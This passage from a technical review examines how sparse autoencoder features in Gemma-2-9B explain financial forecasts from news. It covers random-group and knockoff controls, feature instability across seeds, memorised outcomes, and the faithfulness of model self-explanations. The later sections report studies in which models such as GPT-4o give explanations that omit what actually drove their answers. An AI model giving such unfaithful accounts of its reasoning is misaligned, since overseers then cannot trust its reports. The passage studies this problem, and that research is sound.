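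The association between SAE features and the market's state was the first result to fail. In an earlier version of the work, the features had identified the state with a perfect F1 score of 1.00, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But some of the model's inputs had also helped to define the three states, and an extra training task had taught the model to recognise them. Without these advantages, the score fell to 0.398, compared with 0.435 for a simple regression on the raw inputs and 0.364 for features from an untrained network.

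The ablation result looks much stronger, but the random control may be weak. Removing the active features at the last layer raised the mean squared error of the forecasts by 0.122, while removing the same number of random features raised it by 0.000019. Only 67 of the about 1,024 features in that layer's dictionary were ever active. If the random features came from the whole dictionary, typically only four or five of the 67 removed would have been active, and removing inactive features has no effect.

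The size of the increase is also suspicious. The intact model has a mean squared error of about 0.0018 and an out-of-sample $R^2$ of about −0.008, so always predicting the average return would do about as well. Losing useful information could therefore hardly raise the error. An increase of 0.122 means that the ablated network's forecasts were very inaccurate, probably because the edit pushed its internal state far outside the natural range.

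The sufficiency test also failed, since the active features alone could not reproduce the model's forecasts. Roy and colleagues therefore claim only "connectivity", meaning that the features affect the output in some way. That is a fair reading, and it amounts to saying that changing the features gives some control over the output.

*TimeSAE* describes steering in MOMENT-1-large, a general-purpose time-series model. Changing individual features shifted the model's forecasts in predictable, linear ways, which is also evidence of control. The SAE had an $R^2$ of 0.79, so its features did not capture about a fifth of the variation in the model's activations. A different paper with the same name, *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), presents an unrelated method for explaining a forecasting model. That method has no access to the model's activations, so it cannot test whether the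 model uses an internal feature.

Neither the Mamba study nor the work on MOMENT examines a language model that reads text. They are useful examples of how to interpret interventions, but they provide no evidence about which concepts Gemma uses when it forecasts from news.

### A worked test for central bank bond-buying

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Gemma uses the concept of Quantitative Easing when it forecasts the Treasury bill rate. The researcher writes 200 pairs of short alerts, such as "The Federal Reserve will buy $100 billion of bonds" and "The pension fund will buy $100 billion of bonds". The two alerts in each pair have the same number of tokens, so their token positions line up. The forecast score is again the log-odds of P against N, and the concept consists of 60 features at layer 20. The figures below are invented.

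| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve alert, unedited | −1.00 |
| Pension fund alert, unedited | −0.20 |
| Federal Reserve alert with the concept's values from the pension fund alert | −0.52 |
| Pension fund alert with the concept's values from the Federal Reserve alert | −0.36 |
| Federal Reserve alert after the same swap with matched random features | −0.97 |

Before making any edits, the researcher records the predicted effect of removing the concept. The gradient estimate from attribution patching, summed over features and positions, is a 0.40 rise in the Federal Reserve score.

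The researcher then makes the swap at every position, including those in the question, because earlier layers may already have carried information about the purchase to those positions. The score rises by 0.48, which is close to the prediction and 60% of the natural gap of 0.80. The researcher also records the probability of U, which the log-odds do not include.

The next step repeats the swap with 100 random groups of 60 features, each matched to the concept's features in how often they are active in these alerts and in how much the swap changes the residual stream. These swaps raise the score by 0.03 on average and by at most 0.11, so the concept's effect of 0.48 is too large to be explained by general disruption. If the random groups had often raised the score by 0.40, the result would have been weak evidence that the model uses the bond-buying concept.

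All the copied values come from real alerts, and the researcher reruns the encoder to check that the edited features are close to their targets. Steering at a strength of 100 has a much larger effect, lowering the pension fund score to −2.60. But it raises one feature's activation to 28, though its maximum across the alerts is 12, so the researcher counts the result only as evidence of control.

Installing the 60 features closes only 0.16 of the gap, or 20%. Gemma's bill-rate forecast for these alerts depends substantially on these features, but they are far from sufficient to produce it. The forecast also requires something else in the alert, perhaps a feature for the Federal Reserve itself. If removing the 60 features had changed the score by only 0.03, the researcher would have needed a rescue test before concluding that Gemma did not use the concept, because another group of features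 might have taken over their role.

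## Ruling out chance, unstable features and memorised outcomes

A concept can have a large effect on a forecast, or on a portfolio's Sharpe ratio, for reasons unrelated to its name. Removing any few hundred features from a regression might worsen its performance as much as removing the ones labelled "sentiment". A second SAE trained on the same data might contain no such features. The language model might also have memorised what happened to the company's shares. The February 2026 Brain Scan's table of concept importances could look much the same in all of these cases, and each needs a different control.

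### Random groups of the same size

When Chen and colleagues refitted their return predictor without the Sentiment features, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell by 0.54. To find out whether the meaning of those features matters, a researcher could remove random groups instead. If Sentiment had 300 features, the researcher would draw 300 at random from the full 5,000, refit the predictor, record the loss, and repeat this $B$ times. If $L$ is the concept's loss and $L_b$ is the loss from random group $b$, the p-value is

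$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : L_b \ge L\}}{1 + B}$$

If 4 of 999 random groups cause a portfolio loss of at least 0.54, the p-value is 0.005, and a random choice of features is unlikely to explain the loss.

The random groups should match the concept's group of features in activity as well as in size. In a study of the Mamba forecasting model, Roy and colleagues removed features and measured the change in the model's internal representation. Features chosen for their association with rising, falling or sideways markets had effect sizes of 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.12 to 0.24 for random features. But features chosen only because their activations varied a lot had effect sizes of 0.98 to 0.995. The association with the market therefore added nothing, which could not have been found by comparing with random features alone.

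Liu and Deng used a stricter control in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each feature that promotes a coherent group of tokens with one that does not. The two features came from the same layer, were active at the same position and were matched for size. Removing the coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Part of this gap follows from the design, because the outcome was the logit of the token that the coherent feature promotes most. This bias does not arise when the outcome is a return predictor's Sharpe ratio, which is not defined in terms of either group of features.

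### The argument from cluster size

In the February version, Chen and colleagues argue that concept size does not explain their importances, because concepts with more features do not have larger losses. Their table supports this, with a correlation of about −0.36 between the number of features and the loss across the 17 concepts (95% interval roughly −0.72 to 0.15). But the number of features has a correlation of about +0.35 with the Sharpe ratio from the concept alone (95% interval roughly −0.16 to 0.71). With only 17 concepts, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

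The argument rules out the possibility that the table merely ranks concepts by size, but it cannot show that any one concept matters more than a random group of the same number of features. Suppose that removing 100 random features produces a loss of 0.10 and removing 500 produces a loss of 0.40. Suppose also that removing either of two concepts, one with 100 features and the other with 500, produces a loss of 0.40. Importance does not rise with size here, yet removing the larger concept has no more effect than removing 500 random features. Counting features also ignores how often each one is active.

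### Seventeen tests at once

If a researcher tests 17 concepts at the 5% level and none has a real effect, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{17}$, or about 58%, assuming the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each concept needs a p-value below about 0.3%. Using the rough standard error of 0.12 estimated earlier, a concept would need a loss of about 0.36 to count as different from zero. Sentiment (0.54), Finance/Markets (0.42) and the three concepts at 0.41 would pass. The concept for named entities (0.29) would pass if it were the only one tested, but not after the correction.

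The correction also increases the computing time needed for random groups. The smallest p-value that $B$ groups can give is $1/(1+B)$, so each concept needs at least 339 groups. For 17 concepts that is 5,763 refits, or about four days at one minute each.

### Knockoff features

Testing the 5,000 features one at a time would make the problem much worse, since about 250 useless features would pass at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all of these, along with many useful features. Researchers often limit the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of the selected features that are false positives.

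Knockoffs are artificial features that help rule out chance. Each real feature gets a copy that has the same correlations with all the other features but is generated without using the outcome. Shuffling the feature's values would be simpler, but it would destroy those correlations. A useless feature can receive a large weight because it is correlated with a useful one, and a shuffled copy would never receive a large weight for that reason.

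The researcher then fits one regression to the real features and the copies together, and compares the size of each feature's weight with that of its copy:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A useful feature should beat its copy. For a useless feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The procedure selects every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

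$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate. If 40 features score at least 0.2 and three score −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 4/40, which just meets a target of 10%.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, and the method selected 129 of them at a target of 10%. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of those 129 should be false on average.

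The method tests whether a feature adds information to the other 511, so it can reject a feature that duplicates a selected one, just as leave-one-group-out importance can be zero for a duplicate. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the rejected 75% of features carry no signal relevant to the task is therefore too strong. The whole method also depends on useless features getting negative scores about half the time, so the features with the most negative scores, which Enkhbayar describes as misleading, may be useless.

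The study also has practical weaknesses. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are often exactly zero, so the guarantee is only approximate. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences. The outcome was a human label, so the selected features contain information about a review's tone, whether or not Pythia uses that information.

For the Brain Scan, knockoffs would suit the individual features better than the 17 concepts. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a 10% target requires at least ten selections, so the procedure would select either at least ten of the 17 concepts or none. Applied to all 5,000 features, it could show what proportion of each concept's features are selected. The researcher would have to allow for share prices moving together on the same day, because the guarantee assumes independent observations.

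### Another seed, another set of features

All these tests take the SAE's features as given. An SAE starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines those starting weights. They then looked for the best one-to-one matching between the features of two SAEs. They called a feature shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both led to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

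Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The most similar feature in a second SAE responded to fragments of longer words.

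The Brain Scan's SAE is as wide as the one for Llama, and agreement fell as SAEs became wider. But in those two cases Paulo and Belrose tested SAEs on the outputs of feedforward components, and they did not test the JumpReLU type that Gemma Scope uses, so the figure for Gemma could be higher or lower. DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Two of these SAEs may agree for that reason alone, so comparing them would not settle the question.

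Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in another run. The average was about 0.75, and most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features were active at 0.18% of tokens and the stable ones at 0.44%. Removing unstable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

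The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same set of directions in each run, so they were not random noise. Suppose a model represents central bank policy in a plane, and an article's vector in that plane is (2, 1). The forecast score's gradient is (0.3, −0.1), so the total contribution is 0.5. One SAE might describe the plane with features along its two axes, and another with features rotated by 45 degrees.

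| | First feature's contribution | Second feature's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features along the axes | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rotated features | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The importance of each feature would change with the seed, but their total would not, which is a good reason to report importance by concept. This helps only if both features are assigned to the same concept. If one were assigned to Quantitative Easing and the other to Monetary Policy, the split of importance between those concepts would still depend on the seed.

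The control is to train several SAEs at layer 20, repeat the naming, grouping and scoring with each, and report the range of each concept's importance. Each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took about 12 hours to train on 500 million tokens with a single processor. SAEs for Gemma-2-9B would take longer, but a university department could train a handful. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed GPT-2's vectors nearly as well as ordinary SAEs.

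### Meaningful features in meaningless networks

Even a feature that reappears in every run may reflect the text more than anything the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models.

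A network with random weights still turns "dividend" into a different vector from "lawsuit", so an SAE can find a feature for each word. Tetlock's work showed that word counts alone can help predict returns, so features from an untrained Gemma might support a profitable portfolio and a persuasive table of concepts. The control is to repeat the whole procedure on Gemma with random weights and compare the resulting table with the one from the trained model. Only the difference between them would reflect what Gemma learned in training.

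Korznikov and colleagues made parts of the SAE random instead. First they created artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which features an SAE recovered. In the more realistic version of this test, some features were much more common than others, and four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Yet three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

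They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting what the SAEs could learn. Some had encoder weights or decoder directions fixed at random values. In others, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
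| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small gaps mean that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real features, but they do not show that trained SAEs are random. Under the limit of 0.8, a direction can keep that similarity to its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to the starting point. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a similarity close to zero, so reaching 0.6 would take substantial learning.

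### Simpler ways to detect a concept

If SAE features describe what a model represents well, they should help to detect concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Its main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope SAEs, so they are unusually relevant to the Brain Scan, although they used the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one.

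For each task, they chose the SAE features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the ordinary vectors. To avoid picking the best method after the fact, they used validation data to choose one method per task and scored only that method on new data. The SAE method was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it among the options slightly lowered average performance. Including it also did not help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

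*AxBench*, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, gave similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Simple methods, such as taking the difference between the average vectors for two sets of texts, detected concepts better than SAEs did. Prompting was the best way to steer the models.

Defenders of SAEs answer that these comparisons test the wrong use. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified, and less useful for acting on concepts already known. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise do not rule out other uses. On this view, an SAE suits the bottom-up clustering in the February Brain Scan. The November version begins with 46 known topics, so a probe for each topic would be an obvious alternative to an SAE.

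In the November version, the portfolio does better with SAE features than with dense embeddings, which seems to contradict the negative results. The choice of layer could explain part of this advantage, because the SAE features come from layer 20 and the dense embeddings come from Gemma's final layer. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes worked best at layer 20. The November version doesn't compare the SAE features with a regression on the ordinary layer 20 vector that the SAE takes as input.

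Training an SAE for the task may also help. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) presents ClassifSAE, an SAE with an added classifier and a penalty on how often features are active. The paper compares it with several alternatives, including a standard TopK SAE and ConceptSHAP. ConceptSHAP looks for a set of directions that together are enough to recover a model's predictions, then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among them. Le Bail and colleagues report that ClassifSAE made the concepts more interpretable and increased their causal effect on the classification. A finance researcher could train this type of SAE on news alerts, but if it learns from returns, it would have to be tested on later ones.

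### When the model remembers what happened

On the evening of 8 March 2023, the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank announced that it would sell new shares. Its share price fell by 60% the next day, and regulators closed the bank the following day. An alert about the share sale describes a fairly ordinary transaction, but the bank's name alone might activate features for insolvency in Gemma 2. Google released the model in June 2024, so its training text could have included many accounts of the collapse.

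An attribution would then credit Financial Distress with a correct forecast. It might be faithful, because the insolvency features would have lowered the forecast score, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had inferred distress from the news. This risk applies to nearly all the Brain Scan's data, since the company alerts run from 2015 to 2024 and the *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021.

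*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall exact values of major economic indicators from before their training data ended, even when told to ignore later information. A correct forecast for that period is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill.

Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza (2025), in *AI's Predictable Memory and Its Implications for Finance*, tested how much models had memorised by asking them for past returns without giving them any news. Recall was worse in smaller models and for more detailed data. A model might correctly give the whole market's return for a year but not one company's return on a particular day.

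Chen and colleagues rely on this result because Gemma-2-9B is small and their portfolios depend on daily returns for single companies. This gives reasonable grounds to doubt that the model recalled exact numbers, but weaker grounds to doubt that it used a general impression of a company. A model that cannot state a bank's return on 9 March 2023 may still associate the bank's name with failure.

They also argue that memory cannot explain the differences between their portfolios, because all of them use the same model and news. For steering, the argument assumes that pushing the model towards or away from positive sentiment does not change how much the model relies on memory. For SAE features and dense embeddings, it assumes that memory is equally easy to extract from layer 20 and from the final layer. Even if both assumptions hold, so that memory does not affect the comparison between portfolios,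 it could still change the ranking of concepts within one of them.

The defence based on daily returns does not cover the macroeconomic forecasts, because models recall national statistics well. Chen and colleagues accept that memory may affect the forecasts' agreement with surveys, and say that they aim to explain the forecasts, not to establish their accuracy. At least one forecast shows little sign of memory, since a model recalling 2008 would be unlikely to forecast a sharp rise in the Treasury bill rate.

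The November version also has a look-ahead bias unrelated to the language model's memory. For their smaller portfolios, Chen and colleagues rank the features once, by regression weights averaged over all the estimation windows, and use the same top features in every year. The choice of features for the early years therefore depends on later returns. This may have raised the Sharpe ratio of 3.84 for the portfolio with 50 features. The ratio of 5.22 for the portfolio with all 7,278 features does not depend on the ranking.

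### Names and dates as carriers of memory

A model needs to know the company and the time to recall what the company's shares did, so concepts for names and dates are the obvious ones to check for memorisation. In the February table, the concept for named entities has a loss of 0.29 and Temporal Concepts has a loss of 0.41, but these losses are weak evidence for or against memorisation.

Because the regression learns its weights from past alerts, a feature that marks the date "9 March 2023" cannot have a useful weight before that date. If the language model recalls a company's collapse, this can help the regression only through a feature that meant the same thing in earlier years, such as one for insolvency or bad news. The attribution would then credit Financial Distress or Sentiment, even though the name and date prompted the recall.

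Removing the name features from the regression does not test whether the language model memorised the outcome, because the model has still processed the name, and whatever it recalled can still affect the remaining features.

Name features could carry memorised outcomes directly if they are more active for companies that are well represented in the model's training text, like the known-name feature that Che and Li tested. Training text that runs to 2024 will cover companies that became famous after 2016, many of them because their shares did well. A regression fitted to alerts from 2015 to 2018 could therefore link fame to positive returns, and that link would keep predicting returns until the training data ended. The effect need not be small, because a share that rises tenfold in five years gains about 0.18% per trading day.

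Dates alone are less useful. A date might trigger recall of the market's fall in March 2020, but a long-short portfolio largely cancels market-wide movements. Macroeconomic forecasts have no such cancellation, and a date may be all the model needs to recall the path of interest rates.

Names and dates may also matter only in combination, as two data leaks did in Roy and colleagues' work. Their features identified the state of the market perfectly with both leaks, but the F1 score never exceeded about 0.40 with only one. A researcher should therefore remove names alone, dates alone, and both together.

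### Hidden names, later news and older models

Names, products and dates have to be removed from the text before the language model processes it. A program replaces them with neutral words, and the researcher recomputes the forecasts and attributions. If Financial Distress contributes −0.9 to the score for the Silicon Valley Bank alert but only −0.1 after the bank's name is replaced, most of its contribution depended on the name.

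That does not prove the model remembered the outcome, because a name also carries legitimate information. In March 2023, a well-informed analyst would have known that this bank had unusually many large deposits from technology companies. Replacing the name with a similar bank's gives a better comparison than leaving it blank, but it cannot fully separate what was known before the alert from knowledge of what happened afterwards.

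Masking can also fail to hide the company. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models were very good at working out hidden identities from small clues. A researcher should ask the model to guess the company from each masked alert and separately analyse the alerts where it fails.

Masking company names sometimes improves the forecasts. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis*, found that headlines without company names gave better trading results during the period covered by GPT-3.5's training data. They suggest that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its assessment of the headline, and that this effect was larger than look-ahead bias. Removing names may therefore raise or lower a concept's importance, and either change has more than one possible explanation.

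News from after the end of training avoids these problems, because the model cannot remember outcomes that had not yet happened. Lopez-Lira and Tang used this design for ChatGPT. But Gemma 2 was released in June 2024, which leaves only about six months of the Brain Scan's data. If the standard error of a concept's loss is 0.12 over eight years, it is about 0.48 over six months, so even a loss of 0.54 for Sentiment would be hard to distinguish from chance. Extending the data to December 2026 would lower the standard error to about 0.21, which is low enough to check the largest losses but not to rank them.

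The two controls are more informative together. Suppose hiding names lowers the loss for Financial Distress by 0.30 in news from before the end of training and by 0.10 in later news. The 0.10 drop reflects the legitimate use of names, so the remaining 0.20 estimates the part due to memory, provided that names have not become more or less useful for other reasons.

The most thorough control is a language model trained only on text from before the news. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models, each on text up to a different date. Portfolios based on these models had Sharpe ratios comparable to those based on a much larger Llama model, which suggests that look-ahead bias is modest when forecasting daily returns from news.

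Tables of concepts from such models cannot yet be interpreted without more work, because each model would need its own SAE. A feature for insolvency in the 2016 model might have no counterpart in the 2017 model, either because the language model had changed or because SAE training had produced different features. To tell which, researchers would have to train several SAEs for each year and compare whole concepts instead of single features.

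## Comparing attributions with the model's own explanations and with edited inputs

A researcher can also gather evidence about a forecast without access to the model's activations, either by asking the model which concepts mattered or by changing the article and checking whether the forecast changes. Both methods take few resources, and their results can conflict with an attribution computed from features.

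### Weights that sum to 100

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues compare the gradient scores with Gemma's self-reports. Gemma receives an article, the name of an economic variable and a numbered list of the 46 topics. It must select topics as "genuinely relevant" to predicting the variable, give them positive weights that sum to 100, and make the prediction. Chen and colleagues average each topic's weight over articles and months, then correlate the 46 averages for each variable with the average sizes of the topics' gradient scores.

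The correlation is significant for every variable except state and local government consumption, residential investment, the Treasury bill rate and the AAA bond rate, and some of the significant correlations are substantial. The paper's abstract calls this a "stark disconnect". The results are closer to the description in the body, which says that the two accounts "agree only partially" and calls even partial agreement remarkable.

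A statistically insignificant correlation can still reflect some agreement. With 46 topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level, or 0.25 at the 10% level, which is the loosest level Chen and colleagues mark. A correlation of 0.28 would have a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.53, which is consistent with anything from no agreement to fairly good agreement.

A high correlation can also mislead, because it compares averages across forecasts. Suppose the gradient method attributes one bond forecast 80% to Monetary Policy and 20% to Commodities, and a second forecast 20% to Monetary Policy and 80% to Commodities. If Gemma's explanations give the reverse split each time, both sets of attributions average 50% for each topic, even though they disagree on both forecasts.

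### Why disagreement does not settle which account is wrong

The gradient scores and the self-reports come from different prompts. Gemma answers with a single character for the gradient scores, but for the self-report it writes the topics and weights first, so they become part of the input for its prediction. The two predictions might differ.

The self-report prompt also asks which topics are relevant to the prediction, which an economist could answer without knowing anything about Gemma. The weights may therefore reflect Gemma's view of what should affect bond rates rather than what affected its own answer.

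Even a perfectly accurate self-report could disagree with the gradient scores, because opposite effects within a month cancel in those scores but not in the weights, which are always positive.

A low correlation may mean that Gemma's stated reasons are inaccurate, that the gradients are poor estimates of the features' effects, or that some features are mislabeled. Computing the gradients under the self-report prompt and comparing the two accounts article by article would remove two differences between them. To find out which account is wrong, a researcher would still have to change something, such as the input, and measure the effect on the forecast.

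### A wrong reason for a wrong forecast

Gemma's mistaken Treasury bill forecast shows how hard it is to interpret a written explanation. Chen and colleagues told Gemma that a housing bubble had caused an economic crisis, then asked what would happen to the Treasury bill rate and why. Gemma predicted that the rate would rise because worried investors would buy the bills, "increasing demand and pushing up their rates". But greater demand would raise the price of the bills, which lowers their rate.

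Chen and colleagues use this explanation to diagnose the error, although they argue elsewhere that such explanations are unreliable. The diagnosis could be right, because an implausible explanation can still be faithful, and Gemma may have confused the price with the rate. But in another of their experiments, Gemma correctly answers that bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so it does not always confuse them. It may have answered "increase" for some other reason and then generated a justification to fit.

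A researcher could test this by starting Gemma's reply with the word "decrease" and letting the model complete it. If the completion included the explanation that demand for safe assets pushes rates down, the confusion in the original explanation would look more like a justification for the original answer than its cause.

### Models trained to hold known preferences

Self-reports are easier to check when researchers know what the model's reasons should be. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences with random weights. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options that differ in five attributes. Macbeth, for example, is looking for a condo. A character prefers the option with the higher score

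$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the rescaled value of an attribute, such as ceiling height, and $\omega_i$ is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. The models trained on 50 choices per character but never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighted each attribute.

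| Correlation of reported weights with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. The highest correlation researchers have found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. Training on correct reports also helped with new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. These ordinary preferences are more like Gemma's forecasts than the random weights are, but common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports.

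*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature, but notes that training may have given the models stored facts about their preferences. A model could then report "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" without monitoring how it chooses.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined whether choices and reports have a common cause. They repeated the training on Qwen3-32B, an open model. Early in training, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. These figures later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained on reports. A model can therefore make good decisions for some time before it can describe them.

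They then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For each model, they used integrated gradients to measure how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. To make a similar comparison for Gemma, one would trace its stated topic weights to SAE features and check whether the same features drive its P or N answer.

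There are reasons to expect less from Gemma-2-9B. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports became negatively correlated with their choices. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight open models to report whether researchers had intervened in their computation, and found their reports indistinguishable from guessing. Linear probes detected the interventions from the same activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy (chance was 50%), so information can be present in the activations without appearing in the model's reports. A model trained specifically for the task was almost perfect.

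AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested the same Gemma model on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences from tables of financial data. They estimated each input's effect with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that replaces inputs with typical values and reruns the model. They also asked Gemma whether each input would have a positive, neutral or negative effect. Its answers matched the estimated direction for 27 of 47 inputs. The match rate averaged 57.2% over the three tasks, compared with 33% for random guessing and 29% to 47% for the three other models.

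That is well above chance but too low to rely on for any single input. As in the Brain Scan, the question was about the task in general, so Gemma could correctly describe how debt affects bankruptcy and still use debt wrongly in its own predictions.

### Comparing explanations with edited questions

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer by editing concepts in the input. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5 choosing between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. The model preferred the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, but none of its explanations mentioned gender.

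Their method generalises this test. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. If the original answer probabilities are $p_y$ and the new ones are $p'_y$, the effect of the edit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved:

$$D = \sum_y p'_y \ln \frac{p'_y}{p_y}$$

If changing a rate rise to a rate cut moves the probabilities of P, N and U from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the effect is 0.44. Unlike the log-odds of P against N, this measure detects an edit that only makes the model less certain.

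The method then measures how often the explanations present each concept as influential. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the measured effects. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty is large (the 90% interval for GPT-4o on the bias questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86), so the scores are weak evidence of which model is more faithful.

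In one of the failures, the question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answer, at 0.64, but its explanations never mentioned wealth and always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03.

Other studies also use edits but define faithfulness differently. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict these answers, though the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit inputs to try to reverse their own predictions.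 Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, which is another reason for caution about small models.

Training may also make a model's explanations more faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts a factor into a prompt, then rewards the model for mentioning the factor if it changed the decision and for leaving it out if it didn't. A model that lists everything in the prompt therefore won't always earn the reward.

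### Removing facts from financial text

Editing the input can also show how much each piece of text contributes to a financial score. In *FinLLM-KG*, Iacovides, Hannibal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a news article and four facts from the company's latest annual report, and the model produced a sentiment score between −1 and 1. They reran the model with all 16 combinations of the four facts and computed each fact's exact Shapley value.

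In their example, the article scored −0.866 without the background facts and 0.790 with them, so the four Shapley values sum to 1.656. The facts changed the score from negative to positive, even though the model was instructed to use them only as guidance. An attribution limited to the article's sentences could have missed this effect. However, each value applies to a particular statement, and a statement about a partnership with Microsoft may affect the score through several concepts.

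### Changing momentum in a table of shares

Numerical inputs are easier to edit cleanly than prose. In *From Language-Model Stock Rankings to Testable Economic Rules*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) hid company names and dates and asked four OpenAI models to score shares from nine characteristics, each given as a percentile between 0 and 1. Two of the characteristics measured momentum, which is past price growth, over roughly six and twelve months, excluding the latest month. Momentum is therefore technical information in the proper sense.

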